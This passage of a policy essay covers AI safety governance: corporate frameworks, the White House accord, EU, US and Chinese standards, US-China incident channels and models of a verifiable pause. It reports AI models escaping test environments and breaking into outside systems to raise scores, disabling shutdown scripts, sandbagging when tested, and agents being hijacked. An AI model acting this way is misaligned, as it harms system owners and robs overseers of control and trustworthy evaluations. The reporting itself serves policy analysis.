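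OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, including Zhipu AI, the Chinese firm now called Z.ai. Some safeguards spread as well. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with its stricter protections against biological misuse, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

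Government pressure, as well as competition, led companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked for these policies before its 2023 summit, and governments organised the Seoul promises. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Companies may also have been preparing for rules they expected.

Later revisions to companies' safety commitments show how competition can weaken them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

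In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development on its own. It had wanted other companies to follow its example, but it now argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

The change does not prove that the original policy failed. A promise that depends on what rivals do resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both companies stay slow because each will go slowly as long as the other does. But in the model, each company can see what its rival is doing and knows that racing will bring a response. A clause that only permits a company to lower its standards gives rivals no comparable reason to keep theirs high.

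Outside ratings suggest that the race to the top has not gone far. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute probably grades strictly because of its views, but it applied the same standards to every company, and the differences between them were large.

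Spending is harder to measure because companies do not routinely publish how much of their computing goes to safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of published AI research between 2017 and 2022. That estimate is old and excludes unpublished company work.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, publicly criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety and soon joined Anthropic. Competition helps safety here, since a company that neglects safety can lose researchers who care about it to a rival.

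### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the one-page document they committed themselves to:

1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
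2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord contains no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and leaves possible laws for later. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but only if the auditor knew about them and could tell someone with the power to act.

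The accord also leaves each company free to choose its speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because a company would gain as much from speeding up as before. It could still lower the risk by making companies spend more on safety, within the limits of the 25 per cent example. The accord's main purpose is to find problems through audits, which the model does not cover. Auditors that the companies choose and pay may also be lenient with them, as some ship inspectors have been.

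An agreement that did limit speed would face a difficulty under domestic competition law, which can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Lawyers have already raised this concern about the accord's plan for the companies to meet regularly and set standards. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. That may be right, but a company that wants to avoid a common limit could still cite the legal risk as a reason not to join.

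### A limit on how capable models may become

By autumn 2026 several company leaders were asking for such a limit. In September Amodei called for slowing the development of the most capable systems so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon expressed support. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to make pacing AI development possible. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies from new competitors. A limit could both give safety research more time and protect those companies, so a company might support it because it fears the race or because it is winning.

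On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions.

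Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

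Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit on one measure encourages companies to compete on whatever it leaves out. Tanker designers, for example, met the ballast-tank rule at the expense of safety in a grounding. A measure that combined many tests might work better, though it would give companies more to argue about. Whatever the measure, rivals would also need to check the figures for a company's unreleased models, since it could use those to get ahead in secret.

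## AI safety standards in the European Union, the United States and China

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a model's capability, and governments face similar choices when they write safety standards. Competition between governments to spread their own standards could raise safety requirements, as car exports tightened exhaust limits, but only if the strictest standards spread.

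European and Chinese officials now describe the dangers of AI in similar terms, but American and Chinese regulators have not adopted each other's tests.

### What a safety standard contains

A full AI safety standard has four parts. It identifies a risk, such as a model copying itself to a computer its developer does not control. It defines a test, which might give the model 100 chances to do this on a closed network. It sets a threshold, such as five successes, at which the developer must act. It also specifies whom the developer must notify and how quickly.

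Many standards let companies choose their own tests and thresholds. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, record how it deals with them and audit itself. An outside body can then certify the organisation. A company that accepts a high risk and documents it well could still be certified.

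ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, has spread to rival countries. Anthropic and several large cloud companies hold certificates, which help them sell to cautious corporate customers. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, although an American organisation runs the secretariat of the committee that wrote it. But the standard was easy to adopt because it sets so few requirements for how safe a model must be. European standards bodies decided to write a separate one because EU law is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to ensure that organisations are well run.

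### The EU's code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers risky uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. For the risky uses, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to supply technical standards by 2025. They missed the deadline, which is partly why the EU postponed duties due to start in August 2026. One of these duties, assessing how a system affects people's rights, now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

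The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Independent experts wrote a code that shows companies how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

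Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory promises always to assess four dangers: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it must define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that the developer repeats until every risk is acceptable.

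The company must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, the company must report the incident within two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

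The EU rules are more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, but each company still chooses its own risk tiers. One developer might act when a model succeeds at copying itself in 5 per cent of attempts, and another at 40 per cent. Both could comply if they justified their choices to the AI Office.

The code also relies on companies noticing what their models do. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into an outside company, and a five-day deadline that starts on discovery would have had no effect during that time.

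Under another clause, signatories need not follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible, since thieves have little reason to steal a weaker model. But it means a Chinese developer that has not signed the code can release signatories from this duty by publishing a more capable model.

### The first enforcement test

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a 3 per cent fine would equal 15 per cent of its annual EU revenue.

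Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called that summer's AI escapes the first test of these rules. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December or slip to January.

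The companies may have a good defence because the models escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such testing, since it exempts some research. Signatories to the voluntary code did promise to manage risk during development as well as after release, but that promise may not extend the Act's scope. If the Act does not cover testing, the EU can control what companies sell in Europe but has little control over experiments in American data centres.

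### American standards without a gatekeeper

In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. That June his administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily and helps write voluntary standards, but it cannot block a release. One of its tasks is to protect American technology from what the administration considers unnecessary foreign regulation.

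The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set world standards. In its view, other countries will build on American chips and models and adopt the accompanying technical rules. This process does not ensure that the rules are strict. The plan favors wide adoption, so a safety requirement that slowed sales would work against it.

CAISI's tests can still put pressure on foreign companies. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. The result clearly suited the administration, but it also gave DeepSeek a commercial reason to fix the weakness, because foreign customers don't want agents that strangers can take over.

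### China's strict rules and its advisory ones

China already requires companies to meet numerical thresholds. A company must pass a security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the public. In 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. These requirements formed the basis of a national standard in 2025.

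The first risks on the list of 31 concern content that threatens the state or its official values. The Chinese government therefore checks most strictly for the domestic dangers it cares most about, and rival countries gain little from those checks.

TC260 covers the dangers that cross borders separately in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 杭州网's news report *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is voluntary but gives regulators a standard for judging companies. He also expects companies that follow it to win users' trust. The framework could gain force over time, as the chatbot requirements did.

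TC260 revises the framework every year. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in the previous version about loss of control and the misuse of models that anyone can download. The new version also lists the risks of AI agents separately. TC260 writes that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can predict or control.

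### Loss of control in the two texts

The EU code and the Chinese framework both cover the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

| | EU code of practice | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Models take permissions or resources without authorisation, evade safeguards, deceive testers or refuse instructions |
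| The response | The developer tests the model and does not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans keep AI under human control |
| How to grade the risk | Mainly by what the model can do | By where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it |
| Who checks | The company, outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | The company, third parties, and regulators through spot checks |
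| Legal force | Voluntary, but backed by a binding law with fines | Advisory |

The descriptions of the danger are very similar. Samwald and colleagues count a model as deceptive if it detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. TC260 describes the same behaviour, as well as models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It attributes these examples to industry reports, and the last closely matches what OpenAI disclosed in July. Information about an accident can therefore reach a rival country's standards writers within two months if the company involved publishes it.

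The EU and China differ more in what they require after a company finds a risk. If a company finds before release that its model edits the script meant to shut it down, the EU code requires it to compare this with its risk tiers, add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, and justify the release to the AI Office. A Chinese company that follows the framework would have good reason to test for the same behaviour, but the framework alone sets no penalty for releasing the model anyway.

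China grades a system's risk by its use, which has an advantage over the EU's capability-based tiers. A moderately capable model that runs a power grid may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that writes poems, and the EU's tiers could miss this. But a company can only grade a system by its use once it knows the use, so the Chinese approach is less suited to a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has used it.

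Checking may be the weakest part of both the Chinese and European systems. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at China's internet regulator, as saying that regular expert testing of safeguards is still missing. Campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for staff who could verify figures such as how much computing a company had used.

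### Who signed, and who had a reason to

The Commission's list names 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying it "supports AI safety", but xAI objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025).

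Most of the leading American companies accepted European safety rules, even though their government opposed them. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The companies gave up little by signing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published similar safety policies. The code turned those policies into commitments with deadlines and reports to a regulator, which matters now that companies have begun to loosen their policies.

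No major Chinese developer has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not, and notes that the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Some of them might ignore the Act. When Italy's data protection regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Italy blocked the app, but anyone there could still download the model.

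Exhaust limits spread to Japan and Germany because both countries sold cars in the United States, but American and Chinese AI developers sell very little in each other's markets. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese requirements give them no reason to change anything. Many American government offices ban DeepSeek, and better test results would not win their business. The EU is the largest market in which American and Chinese developers could both face the same safety rules, so it has more influence than its own AI industry would give it.

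### One model for the world or a European version?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". It depends on whether a company can cheaply make a separate version of its product for Europe, which for AI varies with the kind of safeguard.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion a year, $2 billion of it in the EU, and the EU requires a test for dangerous abilities that costs $50 million. The company will pay for the test to keep its European sales. Because it sells the same model everywhere, one test also benefits customers in Brazil. Protecting the model from theft has the same wider benefit, since a stolen copy is dangerous everywhere.

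Suppose the EU requires an AI company to use a filter that makes its product slightly more annoying and reduces sales by 1 per cent wherever it is on. Using the filter everywhere would cost $100 million a year, and using it only in Europe would cost $20 million. Unless running two versions costs more than $80 million a year, the company will use the filter only in Europe. If the filter is meant to stop people from building weapons, Europe would still be exposed to unfiltered users elsewhere.

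Companies have already varied their AI products and licences by region. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Meta's licence for some of its 2024 models excluded people based in the EU. These examples concern privacy and legal risk rather than catastrophic misuse, so they may overstate how much companies would vary their safeguards by region. Regional differences are also hard for outsiders to check. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in Europe.

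### Standards that help products work together

Companies can adopt a standard for compatibility even where market access gives them no reason to. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools such as calendars and databases. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and Alibaba and Baidu supported it too. Each new adopter made the protocol more useful to the next, just as each new adopter in the ten-country example lowered the cost of joining for the others, which created a tipping point.

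But the protocol spread because it was convenient, and it had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a tool until its developers added one in March 2025. TC260 now lists the hijacking and poisoning of agents' tools among its risks, and CAISI began an initiative in early 2026 on standards for secure agents that can work together. Both governments therefore want protection against the same attacks. If developers built strong identity checks into a protocol that American and Chinese agents already shared, a company that left them out would lose access to other companies' tools.

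Competition could substitute for binding agreements on identity checks, activity records and a common signal for stopping an agent. It would not work for tests of whether a model hides its abilities, because two companies' products can exchange data even if neither company has run the test.

### Convergence or separate blocs

Besides the list of signatories, several developments suggest that requirements may converge upwards. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework in English and Chinese, based mainly on a draft of the EU code. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for dangerous abilities, much like those of American companies. An expert named Hong told China Daily, a state newspaper, that China was aligning its framework with international norms. These are signs that researchers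 read each other's work, which is useful, but a regulator in Beijing or Washington would still have to require the tests.

The evidence for separate blocs is at least as strong. China's TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The worry about relying on a rival is real, but an American standard is unlikely to include it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Such tariffs would penalize countries for having strict rules, whereas the trade restrictions that helped the ozone treaty work penalized countries that stayed out of it.

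Rivalry also gives politicians an argument for weaker rules. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". They think that companies would spend more on safety if politicians stopped describing AI as a race. In the EU, concern about falling behind helped supporters of the delay to its rules for risky uses.

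Standards may also favour domestic firms. The researchers who urged EU leaders to fully enforce the AI Act argued that this would benefit European companies. A rule can both protect the public and help local firms, as American exhaust limits helped companies that already had the technology to meet them. But foreign governments then have more reason to distrust the rule and less reason to copy it.

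The EU and China are also competing over where countries negotiate. The EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and according to Uuk it hopes that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will help. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 already describes as a platform for coordinating countries' technical standards. Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted such a body at the 2025 summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes the United States. When China hosted APEC in November 2026, senior Chinese official Chen Xu announced an important consensus on AI. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no details.

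## The United States and China: incident talks, verification and a pause

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would keep talking about AI's risks and would set up a way to contact each other about accidents. They announced no limits on AI development, no inspections and no penalties.

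The talks are still the closest thing the two countries have to an AI agreement. Some researchers hope they will lead to a pause that each side can verify. Whether that could work depends partly on technology for monitoring a rival's computers.

### What the two governments agreed

Talks began before Trump returned to office. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

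On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later Trump hosted Xi at the White House. According to the American fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI), with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents.

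China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps. It also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

| | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November | Both leaders called for cooperation |
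| AI incidents | A communication channel | No published details |
| Military matters | A planned memorandum on crisis communication | Humans to take part in major decisions, according to Bessent |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |
| Inspection | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments should use the November talks to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which events to report and how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

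The American government is wary of going that far. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump listed super intelligence among the areas for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than one specifically for AI. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

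The next day Bessent described a more specific result, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes no such agreement, and the two governments have not published a joint text.

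It is unclear whether a separate AI dialogue took place. Bessent had planned one for Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yonhap thought the promised "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting, in which case it happened on 19 November. But China had announced a dialogue specifically about AI, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri, a columnist for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any results from one.

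It is also unclear whether the alert channel is running. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV News in the autumn that he understood it already was. But in November Bessent was still planning to create one, so officials had probably not finished setting it up. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel can do

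If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack from American addresses and might suspect the US government. In a quick call, American officials could explain that it was an accident and how the hospital could stop it. The United States would want to make that call to avoid retaliation, and China would want to receive it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a channel for such calls doesn't need strategic trust because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents.

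Military mistakes are another reason for the United States and China to hold incident talks. CCTV News recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it carried nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence and found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, the two governments would have needed to talk within minutes.

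A channel works only if somebody answers it, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Companies usually learn of an AI incident before their governments do, so unless they have to report it quickly, officials may have nothing to pass on. OpenAI apologised in September for an agent that had broken into an Australian government health agency's data portal in June. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system lacked private-sector involvement and would do little to reduce competition.

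Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Such requirements would be much harder to agree on because they could slow companies down.

### Why a state might race, and why it might stop

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled when a state that is behind in a technology race would deploy something unsafe to catch up.

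Suppose winning is worth 1 to the lagging state and a disaster is worth −2. If the state develops the technology carefully, its rival will certainly win. If it cuts corners, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 per cent chance of losing to the rival. When losing is worth nothing, cutting corners has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the state cuts corners. Now suppose the rival would share some of the benefits, so that losing is worth 0.3. Cutting corners then has an expected payoff of 0.3 + 0.18 − 0.2 = 0.28, while being careful gives 0.3. The state is now careful because losing is less bad, although the technology is as dangerous as before.

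Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead states to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. They think a state's best choice depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning. They therefore disagree with critics of a moratorium, who say that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

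In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The table also assumes that the states are evenly matched and that a state racing against a paused rival wins nine times out of ten. It gives the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning, at which each state's best choice changes.

| | A state pauses if its rival also pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
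|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, losing is worth nothing | above 2.0 | above 22 |
| 15% risk, losing is worth 0.3 | above 1.1 | above 15 |
| 5% risk, losing is worth nothing | above 7.9 | above 75 |

In the first row, two states will race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than twice the value of winning. If they think the harm would be more than 22 times the value of winning, both will pause without any agreement. Between these figures, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. They also describe a world in which the leader pauses but the follower does not, because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

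Most people would surely say that human extinction is more than twice as bad as beating China or the United States is good. So if governments accepted the 15 per cent figure, they would probably be in the world of trust, where diplomacy and verification can help. They may not be, as the last row shows, because a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent needs a much worse catastrophe to justify pausing, and one that puts it near zero will never pause.

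The evidence that governments are becoming more worried is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from scientists and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls do not show how Trump or Xi weighs the danger. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Still, the model counters the claim that racing is always rational.

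In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make catastrophes more likely, including by destabilizing nuclear deterrence, and would leave too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could gain the complete dominance over the loser that would make such a risk worthwhile. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could deliver most of the same benefits with much less danger.

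But the mere fear that a rival's lead would last can be enough to make a government race.

### How long a verified pause could last

To address this fear, an agreement would have to let each state detect a secret advance in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time there would be. Its model has a follower country six months behind the leader and uses the same dangerous period as Gan's earlier model of three companies.

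The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. In Gan's example, copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. It closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag.

That gives the leader some room to pause alone, but not much. Gan also finds that some rules slowing only the leader, such as a monthly limit on risk, can lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. These rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets a racing follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

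Suppose instead that both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each keeps its relative position and faces less danger. Each could still gain by restarting in secret, so they monitor each other. If one catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater loses most of the advantage it would have gained. The agreement can hold as long as neither country spends more on monitoring than it gains from the pause.

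However, both countries keep adding chips while they wait. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because each extra chip adds less than the last. After two years, a country that cheats can do four times as much research each month as it could at the start.

| Months since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to reach the paused leader |
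|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The catch-up time falls by only about half in two years because copying the leader's methods does not depend on the follower's chips. But a shorter catch-up time means that monitoring has to find a cheat sooner, which costs more. Once the time drops below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. The length of the pause that both countries can support depends on its terms:

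| Terms of the pause | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matching safety research, and each can verify the other's | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot start |

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Cheaper monitoring helps more, adding almost 13 months. None of these figures comes close to the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in a plan by the AI Futures Project.

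The dates are only illustrative, because Gan assumed how much each country values the pause and how much monitoring costs. They could easily be too optimistic. Gan fixes the time a cheating leader needs to gain a decisive advantage at 12 months, but if growing computing power also shortened that time, cooperation would end sooner. Gan also treats monitoring only as an expense, although inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Even in the favourable cases, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the two countries have to overcome distrust before the agreement can begin.

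The dates are less reliable than the general point that a pause becomes harder to police each month if it lets computing power grow. An agreement could slow this by limiting the number of new chips as well, but that would be a much bigger sacrifice, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

American restrictions on chip sales to China make a pause easier to police, at least until China makes enough chips of its own. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and take about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. But China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it in second place while the restrictions continued, and Washington tightened them again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

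### What inspectors would have to check

A verified pause would combine several kinds of check, some much closer to ready than others.

| What a rival would want to know | Possible check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does the country have? | Sales records and inspectors who count chips | Possible now for declared sites, but smuggled chips are hard to count |
| Does it have a secret data centre? | Satellite images, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers | Works best for very large sites |
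| Are its chips training a model or running one? | Measurements of power, heat and network traffic, or meters built into chips | Early research, especially against an operator who tries to hide the activity |
| Did a training run happen as declared? | Saved records that inspectors can partly recalculate | Small demonstrations |
| Is its safety research real? | Shared results and visits to laboratories | No agreed measure |

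Counting chips would be a reasonable start for the two countries. But if China declared 500,000 advanced chips and inspectors found them all, China could still break the agreement by secretly training models on them, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. If another 50,000 chips were missing from the sales records, a hidden site could use them to train a smaller model, and better methods would make such a model more powerful each year.

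Built-in meters might solve part of this, but both sides would have to trust the company that makes the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American lawmakers proposed that chips report their location. Nvidia said they did not. Engineers from both countries would probably need to design a meter together and test it by attacking it.

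The last row matters for Gan's result because matching safety research extends the pause only if each country can verify the other's research. Even if inspectors could confirm how much safety research a laboratory did, they would still need to know whether that research made the next model more capable.

Better verification technology could therefore let the two countries make promises that neither can check today, and make the checking cheap enough to continue, but it would not give either country a reason to want the agreement.

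### An accord now or options for later

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the accord six American companies signed in September is better than waiting for an international agreement. Timing is the best argument for this view. The companies signed within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and AI companies may build much more powerful systems in far less time. American audits could find dangerous behaviour next year even without an agreement with China.

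Supporters of an agreement can accept all of this, because the United States can audit its companies and negotiate at the same time. Sacks's argument answers those who want to postpone domestic safeguards until China accepts them too, but it does not show that domestic safeguards are enough. The accord binds no Chinese company and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it does not reduce the fear that a rival will pull ahead.

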